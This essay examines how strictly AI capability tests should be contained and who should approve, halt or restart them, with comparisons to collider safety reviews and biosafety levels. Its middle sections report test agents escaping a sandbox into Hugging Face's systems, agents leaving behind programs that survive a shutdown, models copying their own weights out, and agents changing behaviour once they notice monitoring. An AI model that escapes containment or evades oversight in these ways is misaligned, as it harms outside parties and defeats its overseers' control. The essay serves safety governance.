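# Matching AI containment to possible harm, and who approves dangerous capability tests

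## What a dangerous capability test is, and what has to be decided before one starts

A dangerous capability test measures whether an AI model can do something that could cause serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks or guiding a novice towards a biological weapon. Developers run these tests on their own models, and outside evaluators (companies, non-profits and government institutes) run them on models they did not build. Any capability test measures what a model can do, rather than what it usually does. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, illustrates the difference: a model can be dangerous because it obediently helps a criminal, while another can break its instructions without endangering anyone.

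Dangerous capability tests can themselves cause harm. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. Agents are models that use software tools and act over many steps without a person directing each one. So before a test begins, someone has to decide what the model may access, and someone has to have the authority to approve the test.

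### Why developers test, and why they switch the safeguards off

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI have all published safety frameworks that depend on test results. These frameworks usually set capability thresholds, which are stated levels of ability at which stronger protections become due. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, an industry account of current practice, describes three common ways to assess a model's abilities. The least resource-intensive compares its scores on standard question sets with those of an older model already judged safe. A bottleneck assessment tests for a particular skill that experts think attackers need but lack, such as troubleshooting in a virology laboratory. A threat simulation runs through a large part of an attack from end to end. In the Forum's cyber example, a model finds new flaws in test software and builds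 a complete attack on them without human guidance.

More realistic tests are riskier to run. A simulated attack requires giving the model a computer, tools and a target, whereas a virology quiz gives it nothing to act on.

A score that comes out too low is dangerous because the protections tied to the threshold then never take effect. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists among those elements an intention to test in ways that do not underestimate a model's full capabilities. Ordinary safeguards make this harder. A released model refuses many dangerous requests, and separate filters catch others, so a poor result may mean that the model cannot do the task or only that a safeguard stopped it. If an attacker can remove the refusals, only the model's inability to do the task offers any protection. The Frontier Model Forum says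 that even attackers with few resources can get past refusals with trick prompts or a little further training.

Safeguards-off testing is capability testing with refusals, filters or monitors disabled, so that the result shows the model's full ability. Developers keep special copies of their models for this purpose. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) defines a "pre-mitigation" model as one that refuses no requests. It adds that developers may train a model to be helpful and to refuse in the same process, in which case no earlier, unfiltered version exists and they have to build a "helpful-only" one for the test. *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, an early trial on models since superseded, shows why this extra work is useful. OpenAI's o1 combined extensive dangerous knowledge with strong refusals, while its GPT-4o combined high ability with a readiness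 to comply. Testing only knowledge or only refusals would have missed part of these findings.

Removing a model's refusals still does not reveal everything it can do. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* uses "elicitation" to mean drawing out a model's full range of capabilities with careful prompts, external tools and other aids. One developer's framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), calls for a test version that almost never refuses, but still treats any single result as a lower bound on the model's capabilities because prompting methods and tools keep improving.

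Containment means the technical and organisational limits on what a model under test can reach, affect or send out. The team has to choose these limits before the test, when nobody yet knows how capable the model is. Even afterwards, the test score gives only a lower bound on the model's capability.

### One cyber test, from request to restart

Suppose a developer's security team wants to know whether an unreleased model can find and exploit flaws in ordinary software without help. The team starts by requesting permission to run a test. A useful request names the harm, the kind of attacker who would benefit, and the obstacle the model might remove. CSIS wants such tests to measure all three. Some teams also preregister the test by writing down the protocol and scoring rules beforehand, so that nobody can adjust them to suit the outcome. The request might also include a safety case, which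 is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is acceptably safe in a stated setting.

The request goes to an approver, the person or body whose consent the team needs before the test may start or resume. It can be hard to tell who that is. The Frontier Model Forum describes developers who separate the staff running assessments from the executives making "go/no-go" decisions, but those decisions concern deployment and further training and come after the result, so they don't settle who consents to running the test. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), it remains unclear which consequential decisions AI companies commit to leaving to humans, and people who approve options that agents have prepared tend to ratify what the agents propose. An approver who reads only the testing team's request may likewise tend to approve what the team proposes.

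The team has to decide **which model to test**. It can use the version intended for release, a snapshot from the middle of training, or a low-refusal copy, which it may also train further in the skill under study. That extra training gives the most informative result, but it also produces a model more dangerous than the product will ever be. An approval for "a test of the new model" would omit that key fact.

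One decision is which tools to give the agent. OpenAI's August 2026 technical report describes a research environment that gave agents a command line, Python, a browser and a way to install software packages, all of which are ordinary tools. But *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) points out that a single test can combine an open-ended objective, tools that execute code, a way to search and realistic material, which is much of what a human intruder would want. CSIS argues that safe tests cannot perfectly reproduce real networks and, after the recent failures of containment, should not try. Testers therefore have to give up some realism, and they should state how much when they report the result.

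**What network access will the agent have?** Agents under test work in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to isolate them, but many tasks need software from the internet. OpenAI set the rules separately for each workload. Some ran without internet or tools, while others had limited browsing or could install packages through an internal service. Any such service is also a possible way out of the sandbox. *What went wrong*, a July 2026 CNN article by Gold, reports a stricter option from Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University. Engineers might have to fly to a data centre and plug into the network there instead of running the test in the cloud. That is slow and expensive, which is presumably why people avoid it.

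*Safe AI Evaluation* (Lu, 2026) proposes two boundaries, one inside the other. Evaluators may relax selected safeguards within the inner boundary to see what the model does, but the outer boundary stays in force whatever happens inside.

**Who watches?** Someone needs records good enough to show promptly that an agent has left the permitted area. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* asks for network data and full transcripts during the run. Lu wants monitoring data to go only to human evaluators, because an agent that learns of the monitoring may change its behaviour. Monitoring produces a great deal of material to review, and the people watching have to understand what they see. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that on-call staff at OpenAI traced an alert on 27 June to agents moving through the network and decided that the test did not need to stop.

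**Who may stop it?** Stop authority is the power to halt a test without getting anyone else's agreement first. Using it well takes judgement, because the team set up the test to see bad behaviour and will often want to let an expected failure continue. According to Lu, activity must stop if it could affect real systems or people outside the test, if it exceeds the agreed limits, or if evaluators can no longer monitor it adequately.

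Stopping an agent takes more than disconnecting it, although Ji does want a manual way to cut a model's network access. The agent may have delegated work to another agent, scheduled a task for later or started a program that runs on without it. It may also have set up a program that starts when the agent's regular signal ceases, so that halting the agent triggers the next step. The people in charge therefore need a list of everything the agent started, and a separate check that all of it has ended. On the human side, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) write in *Who Can Say No?* that a stop authority "is a claim, not a fact" if nobody has ever used or tested it.

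**Who may restart a halted test?** If the run finishes undisturbed, the team scores it and passes the result, with its limitations, to whoever decides about protections and release. If someone halted the run, an approver must decide whether to restart it. Lu asks for a checked configuration before any restart and a review of any saved material the new run will reuse, because instructions or altered settings left by the first agents could affect the next ones. Approving a restart is similar to approving a new test, but the approver now has evidence that something went wrong and a team that wants its result. OpenAI intends to clarify who is responsible for several decisions, including approving restoration.

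### Fixed tests and open-ended exploration

The cyber test just described could use a fixed set of tasks. The team might prepare a hundred programs, each with a known flaw and a hidden string of characters that proves success. An approver can read the tasks, see which machines the test covers and ask what would happen if the model solved every task.

In open-ended capability exploration, evaluators give a capable model tools and an environment, without a fixed task list, and try to discover abilities that nobody specified in advance. This is useful because a task list reflects the dangers its writers already feared. But the approver cannot review the possible results one at a time, because the purpose is to find results that nobody has listed. Preregistration also helps less here. The Frontier Model Forum notes that even in more conventional assessments, evaluators often discover the limits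 of their design only while the test is running, and that fixing the plan beforehand may sometimes be undesirable.

A fixed list of tests differs from exploration in degree, because the list sets the agent's goals but not its methods, while exploration leaves both open. Lu observes that a conventional program that fails a test case does not normally devise a new strategy and try again, whereas an agent can make a new plan, look for another tool, delegate or find a route to the goal that no one foresaw.

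Someone approving exploration can mostly just set the limits of the enclosure, such as what the model can reach, how long it may run, how much computing power it gets and which events end the session. Approval of a fixed test can also rely partly on the content of the tasks. Lu offers some support for relying on the enclosure, because checking a narrow safety condition can be easier than solving the task. For example, a rule that blocks the public internet can work without any understanding of the agent's plan. Lu says this does not hold for every safety property. The enclosure also consists largely of software, and the model's unforeseen ability might be the ability to defeat it.

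### Two things that containment is not

Model weights are the numbers a model acquires in training, and whoever copies them has the model. Protecting weights from theft is a separate job from containing a test. A laboratory with excellent security against theft could still let an agent send commands to a stranger's server, and an employee could steal the weights even while a test was perfectly sealed. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) lists more isolated sandboxes, restrictions on internet access and tighter control of weights as separate measures. The two jobs overlap in one case, when a model leaves its sandbox and copies its own weights to a server outside the company's control. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* reports that leading researchers worry about this.

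A released product has a different set of safeguards, including trained refusals, filters on requests and checks on what an agent does for a customer. Safeguards-off testing deliberately removes some or all of them. The public version of a model may therefore be well protected while only a sandbox contains the copy in the laboratory. OpenAI writes that research workloads often lack production safeguards and so need strong isolation.

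Internal deployment, the use of a model by its developer's staff for practical work before or without public release, is not part of the test. If engineers are already using the model to write code, even the strictest sandbox around the test copy does not contain the copy they use.

### The two questions

No test so far has come near the worst outcomes that people in the field discuss. Civilisational-scale harm means harm that could kill a large share of humanity or permanently cripple its institutions. After a break-in, a company can replace stolen passwords and rebuild its servers, although Lu notes that shutdown cannot necessarily undo a change to another organisation's system or retrieve information that has left. After civilisational-scale harm, there may be nobody able to learn from the mistake. Rosenbacke and colleagues conclude that control over irreversible decisions is meaningful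 only if someone can prevent or constrain them beforehand.

One question is whether containment should be stronger when the worst harm a system could cause is greater. Two relevant ideas are proportionality, which requires a measure to be suitable, necessary and not excessive for its aim, and precaution, which means protecting against a serious possible harm before anyone has established how likely it is. They can conflict, and how to weigh a tiny chance of an enormous loss is a separate problem. Test scores will not settle it, because they measure ability. Similarly, CSIS describes a gate that an attacker must reach, whose height shows how difficult a harm is to bring about but not how bad it would be.

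The other question is who should have the authority to let a risky test begin, continue or resume. It arises because people outside the laboratory bear part of the risk without having been asked. In the Transformer article, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, compared the July incident to a new aircraft that crashes on a test flight and hits people who were never passengers.

A good decision about containment doesn't guarantee a good decision about who approves the test, or vice versa. A product manager whose bonus depends on the launch date might approve a test on a machine with no network connection. The containment would be strict, but the wrong person would have chosen it, and nothing would stop the same manager from approving a live connection the next month. An expert panel with no stake in the launch might study the plan carefully and allow one internal service for installing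 software, unaware that the service has a flaw. The containment would then be too weak, even though the panel was independent. According to Gold, neither OpenAI nor the maker of the software that OpenAI's agents exploited knew about the flaw in it.

Rosenbacke and colleagues draw much the same distinction, between technical and institutional control. Technical control is whether anyone can monitor, constrain or stop a system. Institutional control is whether identifiable people have the information, authority, independence and time to decide that someone should do so. They add that institutional control depends on technical control, because an approver with full formal authority still cannot stop a system if the off switch does not work.

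## Whether containment should rise with the severity of the possible harm

A test that could at worst disable a rented server seems to need less containment than one that could help start an epidemic. The usual argument is that stricter containment takes money, staff and time but makes an escape less likely, which is worth more when an escape could do more harm.

### The cost comparison

Call the cost of containment K, the chance that it fails p, the chance that a failure leads to the harm q, and the size of the harm S. The expected loss from the test is p × q × S, so the best containment level is the one with the lowest value of

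K + p × q × S.

In this example with invented numbers, a developer can choose basic, middle or strict containment, and one failure in ten leads to the harm, so q is 0.1. The last three columns give the total, K + p × q × S, for harms of different sizes, with the lowest total in bold.

| Containment | Cost (K) | Chance of failure (p) | Total if S is $100m | Total if S is $10bn | Total if S is $1tn |
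|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $0.1m | 1 in 100 | **$0.2m** | $10.1m | $1,000.1m |
| Middle | $1m | 1 in 1,000 | $1.01m | **$2m** | $101m |
| Strict | $10m | 1 in 10,000 | $10.001m | $10.1m | **$20m** |

Basic containment is best when the possible harm is below $1 billion, the middle level is best from $1 billion to $100 billion, and strict containment is best above that. In general, moving up a level is worthwhile when the extra cost is less than q × S times the fall in p. If S grows while everything else stays the same, the best level can rise but never fall.

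But if only one containment failure in a million would lead to the trillion-dollar harm, basic containment is again the best choice, with a total of about $0.11 million. So a terrible worst case doesn't justify strict containment unless there is some real chance of reaching it. The chance of failure can also depend on the model, because a model that could do enormous damage may also be good at escaping a sandbox.

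The answer also depends on whose losses count. A company worth $10 billion cannot lose more than $10 billion, however much harm it does. If it considers only its own losses, it will choose middle containment for the trillion-dollar harm, because its own total is $2 million, even though the total for everyone is $101 million. Johnson (2016), in *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk*, describes the legal version of this problem. Under an old English rule, a landowner who keeps something dangerous that might escape does so at his own peril, because he must pay for the damage. Johnson writes that catastrophic and irreversible risks are instead "at everyone's peril", since no award of damages could make the person responsible bear the loss.

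Even the right containment level leaves some risk. In the trillion-dollar case, the developer spends $10 million on strict containment and an expected loss of $10 million remains. Comparing containment levels only ranks ways of running the test, so someone still has to ask whether the test is worth the combined $20 million. If it isn't, the best choice is not to run it.

Civilisational-scale harm is even harder to price, and people who study such risks often count expected deaths instead. Johnson calculates that a one-in-10,000 risk of a million deaths is equivalent to 100 certain deaths, and that the same risk of everyone dying is equivalent to more than 700,000.

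### Particle colliders and the end of the world

Physicists have had to decide whether to run experiments that some people feared would destroy the Earth. The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), at Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States, collides gold nuclei at very high energies. Before it started up in 2000, the main worry was that it might create a strangelet, a hypothetical lump of matter that might absorb ordinary nuclei and grow until it had converted the whole planet. Nobody could have contained a strangelet like that, so there was no containment level to choose. The case is therefore relevant to only one part of the cost comparison, which is how people judge a tiny chance of an enormous loss.

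Brookhaven's director commissioned the safety review from four physicists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Yale and the Institute for Advanced Study. *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, by Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, relied mainly on theory. A disaster would require strange matter to be stable, small lumps of it to last long enough, those lumps to have a negative charge, and the collider to produce them. The reviewers thought each condition unlikely.

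They also looked for evidence in nature. Cosmic rays have been hitting the Moon for billions of years without turning it into strange matter, so collisions like these can produce dangerous strangelets only very rarely, if at all. How rarely depends on which cosmic-ray collisions count as similar enough to RHIC's.

Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, used exploding stars instead. All three worked in the theory division of CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. Cosmic rays also collide with each other in space, and any slow strangelets they produced would end up inside new stars and destroy them in explosions resembling supernovas. Astronomers see only a few supernovas per thousand years in a typical galaxy, which limits how often such explosions can occur.

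Both groups put upper bounds on the chance of catastrophe over RHIC's planned ten years of operation. The last column below shows each bound multiplied by the six billion people then alive.

| Evidence, and the collisions that count as similar | Upper bound on the risk | Expected deaths at the bound |
|---|---|---|
| Moon: iron hitting iron, at lower energies than RHIC's | 2 in 100 billion | 0.12 |
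| Moon: gold hitting iron, at lower energies | 2 in a million | 12,000 |
| Moon: iron hitting iron, at RHIC's energies | 1 in 100,000 | 60,000 |
| Moon: gold hitting iron, at RHIC's energies | no useful bound | none calculable |
| Supernovas: heavy nuclei colliding in space | 2 in 100 million | 120 |

The idea of converting the bounds into deaths comes from *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent 2003). Kent, a Cambridge physicist, stresses that the bounds are not estimates. The true risk may well be zero, and is zero if current theory is right. But someone who relies on the bound alone has to be willing to go ahead even if the true risk is as high as the bound allows. Kent therefore asks whether RHIC would have received permission if everyone had known that it would kill exactly 120 people, and thinks it clearly would not.

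Dar and colleagues concluded from the same bound that RHIC could safely run for 500 million years. At a risk of two in a billion per year, the expected number of catastrophes over that period is one. Kent reports that De Rújula called it "absurd" to multiply the bound by the world's population. Kent defends the multiplication on the grounds that societies normally treat one disaster that kills many people as at least as bad as the same number of separate deaths, so if anything it understates the harm. He also compares the bounds with British rules on nuclear waste, which allow at most a one-in-a-million chance per year of killing about five people. Applied consistently to the whole human population, that standard would require a risk well below one in 10<sup>15</sup> per year. Kent gets one in 10<sup>22</sup> when he also counts future generations.

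This supports the claim that severity should count. Physicists publicly treated a chance of two in 100 million as negligible until someone multiplied it by what was at stake. It does not show that RHIC was dangerous, because Jaffe and colleagues based their safety case on theory, which Kent did not set out to assess.

The reviewers did not weigh severity either. In the first version of their report, they gave weaker bounds, one of them about 1 in 10,000, and called this "a comfortable margin of error". They withdrew the phrase after Kent criticised it. In the revised version, they say they do not try to decide what risk is acceptable or to weigh the probability against the consequences. According to Johnson, American law left that decision to the Department of Energy, which was running the experiment. When US agencies regulate private companies, they often act on a one-in-a-million chance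 of killing a single person.

CERN's Large Hadron Collider (LHC) went through a similar process. CERN's management commissioned a review from five physicists, four of them from its own theory division. Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008), in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, calculated that cosmic rays had already produced the equivalent of about 100,000 LHC programmes on Earth. However, particles produced by cosmic rays fly off at high speed, while those from a collider might be slow enough to remain on Earth. For microscopic black holes, the reviewers addressed this difference by pointing to white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop fast black holes and have survived. They concluded that there was "no basis for any conceivable threat".

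The president of CERN's governing council then asked its Scientific Policy Committee for an independent opinion. CERN describes the committee as 20 independent external scientists, five of whom examined the report in detail. They endorsed it, although the committee's *SPC Report on LSAG Documents* adds that the white-dwarf argument would need further work before it could cover colliders of much higher energy. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) reports that the safety group relied on a black-hole paper that was not yet public. Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote that paper, was also a member of the group.

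Nobody published a figure for the chance of a black-hole disaster at the LHC, but Mangano mentioned a probability below one in 10<sup>40</sup> in a talk at Oxford, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017).

### When the safety argument is wrong

With a probability that small, a mistake somewhere in the reasoning is far more likely than the disaster itself. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, express this as a formula. Let X be the catastrophe and A the case in which the safety argument is sound. Then

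P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

A safety report estimates only the chance of catastrophe if its own argument is sound. Suppose the report puts that chance at one in a billion, that one such argument in a thousand has a serious flaw, and that the chance of catastrophe is one in a thousand if this argument is flawed. The overall chance is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times higher than the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

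Assuming that one argument in a thousand is flawed is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in a thousand and one in a hundred biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as papers in the top journals. The supernova argument for RHIC takes around 30 steps. If each step had a one-in-10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3 per cent, far higher than the risk calculated from the argument.

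The collider arguments had at least one gap that the reviewers missed. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) pointed out in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* that the Earth's survival is weak evidence of safety, because no observers remain on a destroyed planet. RHIC had been running for five years by then. They calculated a new bound that avoided this problem, but *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* argues that their calculation contains a fundamental error.

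Ord and colleagues consider the objection that extra uncertainty could make the true risk lower as well as higher. That is right in general, but an estimate of one in a billion has almost no room to fall, so a flaw can only push it up. They also accept that the chance of error never falls to zero, though it shrinks when several independent arguments support the same conclusion. They praise the black-hole work at CERN for combining arguments this way.

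A test deserves strict containment when someone can describe a plausible route from an escape to the harm. This condition answers the objection that the reasoning forbids everything because some chance of error always remains. Ord and colleagues discuss the case of dropping a pencil, which nobody can prove won't end the world. They answer that nobody knows of any way a pencil could do so, and that refusing to drop it is just as likely to be the fatal choice, so the two possibilities cancel out. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) answers the same objection for AI by saying that the probabilities of disaster people claim are very far from tiny. The pencil argument is more useful here, because that reply works better for AI as a whole than for one test in a sandbox, where the chance of the worst outcome might be tiny.

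The same formula applies to a sandbox. In the invented example, strict containment fails one time in 10,000. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that the engineers' reasoning is flawed, in which case containment would fail one time in ten. The overall chance of failure rises to about 1 in 900, and the expected loss in the trillion-dollar case rises from $10 million to about $110 million.

If the same flaw affects the middle level too, strict containment is still the better choice, at about $120 million in total against $200 million. So an error common to all the levels hardly changes which one to choose, but it can easily change whether to run the test at all. Because of such errors, spending on a second barrier that would fail for different reasons, such as a physical disconnection behind a software filter, adds more protection than spending on a more expensive version of the same filter.

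### The result comes too late

Physicists could check their predictions against billions of years of cosmic rays, but developers have no such record for a new AI model. They test the model because nobody knows what it can do. Since p, q and S all depend on that, developers have to choose the containment for the test before they know how dangerous the model is. Their capability thresholds don't solve this problem, because they usually take effect only after a result shows that the model has reached them.

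A developer could forecast the model's abilities and contain it as if it had the strongest abilities in the forecast range. The developer usually has some evidence for the forecast, such as the previous model's scores and what has changed in training since. But test scores give only a lower bound on what a model can do, and choosing containment requires an upper bound.

Forecasts also fail in fields that people understand much better. Ord and colleagues cite Castle Bravo, an American nuclear test in 1954. The designers predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but their model left out the contribution of lithium-7, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons. Fallout hit parts of the Marshall Islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died. Someone who prepared for the highest predicted yield would have prepared for about half of the actual explosion. For open-ended exploration, it is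 hard even to estimate an upper limit.

A high minimum for every test removes the need to forecast how much harm each one could do, much as biology laboratories apply a standard biosafety level to a whole class of work. Suppose the developer in the invented example makes middle containment compulsory. Compared with basic containment, this raises the total by $0.81 million for a test whose worst harm is $100 million, but lowers it by about $899 million for a test whose worst harm unexpectedly turns out to be $1 trillion. The rule therefore saves money on average if more than about one test in 1,100 is of the second kind, which is a strong argument for a minimum even if nearly all tests turn out to be harmless.

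But the minimum would require the same sandbox for a multiple-choice quiz with no tools as for a simulated attack, and developers who have to pay for that may run fewer tests. The minimum could also be too low. For the trillion-dollar harm, middle containment still costs $81 million more in total than strict containment.

Staged testing starts with tests that give the model little to act on and moves to riskier ones only if the results justify it. Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026) recommend this approach in *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*. Evaluators begin with simple prompts or multiple-choice questions. They can stop if the model clearly fails these simplified tasks, because it is then unlikely to succeed in real conditions. If the results are inconclusive or worrying, they move on to more realistic tasks, longer runs and tool use. Kent had similarly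 suggested that RHIC begin with a tentative set of experiments to check the physics before the full run.

The savings can be large. If a $0.1 million screening test allowed a developer to skip the strict sandbox for nine models out of ten, the average cost would fall from $10 million to $1.1 million. This assumes that the screening test doesn't miss dangerous models, which may be optimistic, since poor prompting or a lack of tools can hide an ability. The developer also has to learn enough from each stage to judge what the model might do in the next. Adding a browser, a longer time limit and network access all at once would leave little basis for that judgment.

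Staged testing is the best of these approaches because it replaces part of the forecast with evidence, but it works best combined with the others. The developer still needs a minimum level of containment for the first stage at which the model gets tools, because that is when evaluators know least about how it will use them. The developer also still needs a forecast, but only of what the model might do at the next stage, which is much easier to get right.

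### Proportionality and precaution

Mougan and colleagues derive their sequence from the principle of proportionality, which is binding under European Union (EU) law. Their paper appeared in *Science* in February 2026 and grew out of workshops held by the European Commission's AI Office, where several of the authors work, although they write in a personal capacity. It concerns how much testing a regulator may demand from developers and does not discuss how securely to contain the tests.

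Mougan and colleagues call an evaluation suitable if it provides enough information about the risk. That depends on whether the evaluation is realistic, sensitive to changes in performance, specific to the risk and scientifically rigorous. They call it necessary if no less burdensome evaluation for the developer is at least as effective, and balanced if the burden does not clearly outweigh the benefit.

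Their example compares three sets of cyber tests. HonestCyberEval shows the model sections of code that contain planted flaws. It is cheap, and a model's failure is informative, but success is only a weak sign of danger because a real attacker gets no such hints. BountyBench is closer to the conditions security experts work in and takes more effort to set up. CyberGym covers the most flaws, is highly realistic and appears to cost the most. A regulator might require HonestCyberEval first, and the others only if there were signs of higher risk.

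The same three requirements would make sense for containment. A measure is suitable if it lowers the chance of an escape that could lead to the harm. It is necessary if nothing less burdensome works as well, and balanced if its burden is not out of proportion to the expected loss it prevents. The later tests in Mougan and colleagues' sequence are more informative partly because they give the model more time and more tools, which also makes the tests more dangerous. Mougan and colleagues do not address this complication. Their measure of burden covers resources and interference with the developer's business, but a full comparison would also have to include the stricter containment that the more realistic tests need.

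The precautionary principle, which allows action before a danger is proven, is another binding principle of EU law. Mougan and colleagues reconcile it with proportionality by giving considerable weight to continuing the evaluations until the evaluators are adequately confident in their estimate of the risk. This works for testing, which aims to produce more evidence, but less well for containment, because the developer has to choose it before the evidence exists.

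In the cost comparison, precaution mostly affects q. A developer cannot set q to zero just because it has no evidence that its model could help someone make a pathogen. Proportionality then governs how the developer uses the number it chooses, and rules out spending $10 million on a sandbox that is hardly safer than the $1 million one. To that extent the two principles are compatible. They conflict when nobody can say whether q is one in ten or one in a million, and no formula settles which level of containment to use. The invented example showed that this difference alone can decide between strict and basic containment.

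Kent proposes agreeing on an acceptable level of risk well before the experiment, with the help of experts who have no stake in it. Otherwise scientists may calculate a number first and then declare it small enough. But such a limit is useful only if someone can estimate the risk. The physicist Arthur Compton reportedly said that he would have stopped the first atomic bomb tests if the chance of a global catastrophe had been above three in a million, and that the calculation came out slightly lower. Kent could find nothing in the Los Alamos analysis that would have let anyone calculate such a figure.

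### Objections to strict containment

A common objection is that strict isolation makes tests unrealistic. An agent that would normally search the internet, install software and ask other systems for help may do badly when it can't. If its developer therefore releases it with weak protections, strict containment has created a larger risk after release than the one it reduced during the test. Mougan and colleagues list realism among the criteria for a suitable evaluation, so by their standard a test could be too isolated to be worth requiring.

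This is a serious drawback, and K should include it along with the price of the hardware. But that doesn't mean the model needs access to the real internet. Evaluators can build a copy of a company network, with software to install and simulated colleagues to deceive, and keep all of it behind a closed outer boundary. The developer can allow for the copy's imperfections by treating the model's success in isolation as strong evidence of danger and its failure as only weak evidence of safety. It would then keep the stronger protections until a more realistic test justified removing them.

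Some tests may have no useful simulated version, such as a test of how a model behaves towards real people who don't know they are part of it. The developer then has to compare the value of the answer with the expected harm from running the test, and when the possible harm is most severe, it may have to do without the answer.

Strict containment also delays research, including research that would make models safer. Kent accepts that tougher standards might delay or prevent some interesting experiments and thinks scientists have to live with this. He also rejects the idea that a new risk is acceptable because a bigger one already exists, an idea that people at CERN and Brookhaven had discussed when comparing colliders with asteroid impacts. An industry that killed 10,000 people a year, he writes, would get little sympathy for pointing out that many more die of natural causes. The same objection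 would apply to a developer that excused its tests by saying that its competitors run riskier ones.

His answer on delay is less convincing for AI. Nothing bad happens while a collider stands idle, but a developer's engineers may already be using the untested model in their daily work. If so, they keep using it without anyone knowing what it can do while a better sandbox is built. The developer can avoid this by restricting internal use until the test is ready. If it won't, the delay is a reason to test sooner, perhaps with a quick early stage that needs no network. It is a weak reason to give the test copy a live network connection, because an escape would add a new danger to the one the developer has already accepted.

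## How biology matches containment to risk and who approves experiments

Biologists faced both questions in the 1970s, when they learned to splice DNA from one species into another. For example, nobody knew whether a common gut bacterium carrying a gene from a tumour virus could spread disease. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists to put off some of these experiments. The following February, about 140 people, most of them biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide how the work could resume.

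The participants agreed that the effectiveness of containment "should match, as closely as possible, the estimated risk". Their statement sorted experiments into minimal, low, moderate and high risk and gave precautions for each. Physical barriers ranged from ordinary laboratory hygiene to isolated rooms with negative air pressure. Biological barriers were bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory, so a spill would matter less. The participants thought no available containment was good enough for a few experiments, such as copying genes from highly dangerous pathogens, and advised scientists not to do them yet.

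The risk estimates were based on very little data, so the participants chose strict precautions and expected to revise them. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US government funder of biomedical research, issued guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them over the following years as the feared harms did not appear.

Most of the people at Asilomar were scientists deciding about their own research, and people who lived near laboratories soon objected. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, held public hearings and imposed a moratorium on the riskier experiments. A board of local residents studied the matter for months and recommended allowing the experiments under somewhat stricter conditions than NIH's. The council adopted those conditions in 1977.

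### The four biosafety levels

US laboratories now use *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories*, a manual from NIH and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), to help choose their containment. The manual is advisory, but funders and regulators often require laboratories to follow it. It describes four biosafety levels (BSL), each adding stricter practices, more safety equipment and more demanding building features to the one below.

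| Level | Typical agents | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| BSL-1 | Microbes that do not make healthy adults ill | Basic hygiene, open benches, a sink |
| BSL-2 | Moderate hazards, such as *Salmonella* | Restricted access, and a ventilated safety cabinet for work that may create airborne droplets |
| BSL-3 | Agents that can cause lethal disease through the air, such as tuberculosis bacteria | A cabinet for all open work, two sets of self-closing doors, air that flows inwards |
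| BSL-4 | Life-threatening agents with no vaccine or treatment, such as Ebola virus | Suits with their own air supply or sealed cabinets, filtered exhaust air, an isolated building or zone |

In the risk assessment, the laboratory first considers how easily the agent infects people, how it spreads, how ill it makes them and whether a treatment exists. It then considers the procedure, because a spinning centrifuge or a needle creates hazards that a sealed tube does not. After choosing a provisional level, the laboratory consults outside experts or a review body, checks that its staff have the necessary skills and keeps the assessment under review. If there is too little information to judge the risk, the manual recommends stricter safeguards than may turn out to be necessary.

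*Mycobacterium tuberculosis*, the bacterium that causes tuberculosis, travels through the air, and fewer than ten cells may be enough to infect someone. The disease can kill, but it usually spreads slowly, and drugs cure most cases. A hospital technician who examines a patient's sputum without creating an aerosol can work at BSL-2. A researcher who grows the bacteria needs BSL-3, because a culture contains far more of them and ordinary handling can put them into the air. The weakened relative used in the BCG vaccine generally needs only BSL-2, even in culture.

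So the containment level applies to a piece of work, not to a species. Biologists classify the agents themselves on a separate scale, risk groups 1 to 4. *M. tuberculosis* is in risk group 3 whether it is in a sputum sample or a flask. The risk group is only a starting point for the assessment, and it is less reliable once somebody has changed the agent's genes. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), on a draft replacement for its guidelines, asks whether risk groups are still a useful baseline for modified agents.

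### Who has to agree before the work starts

The NIH Guidelines, which descend from the 1976 rules, cover work with genetically engineered or synthetic DNA and RNA. They apply to all such work at institutions that receive NIH support for it, even if someone else funds the project. Each institution must set up an institutional biosafety committee (IBC), and the Guidelines sort experiments by who has to approve them. University guides to these categories include Kennesaw State University's *Classification Summary Page for NIH Guidelines* (2021), University of Richmond's *NIH section III designations* and a summary with examples from Middle Tennessee State University (2026).

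| Who must agree, and when | Example |
|---|---|
| The NIH Director and the committee, before the start | Giving a microbe a drug resistance that it is not known to acquire naturally |
| NIH's policy office and the committee, before the start | Inserting genes for toxins that kill at under 100 nanograms per kilogram of body weight |
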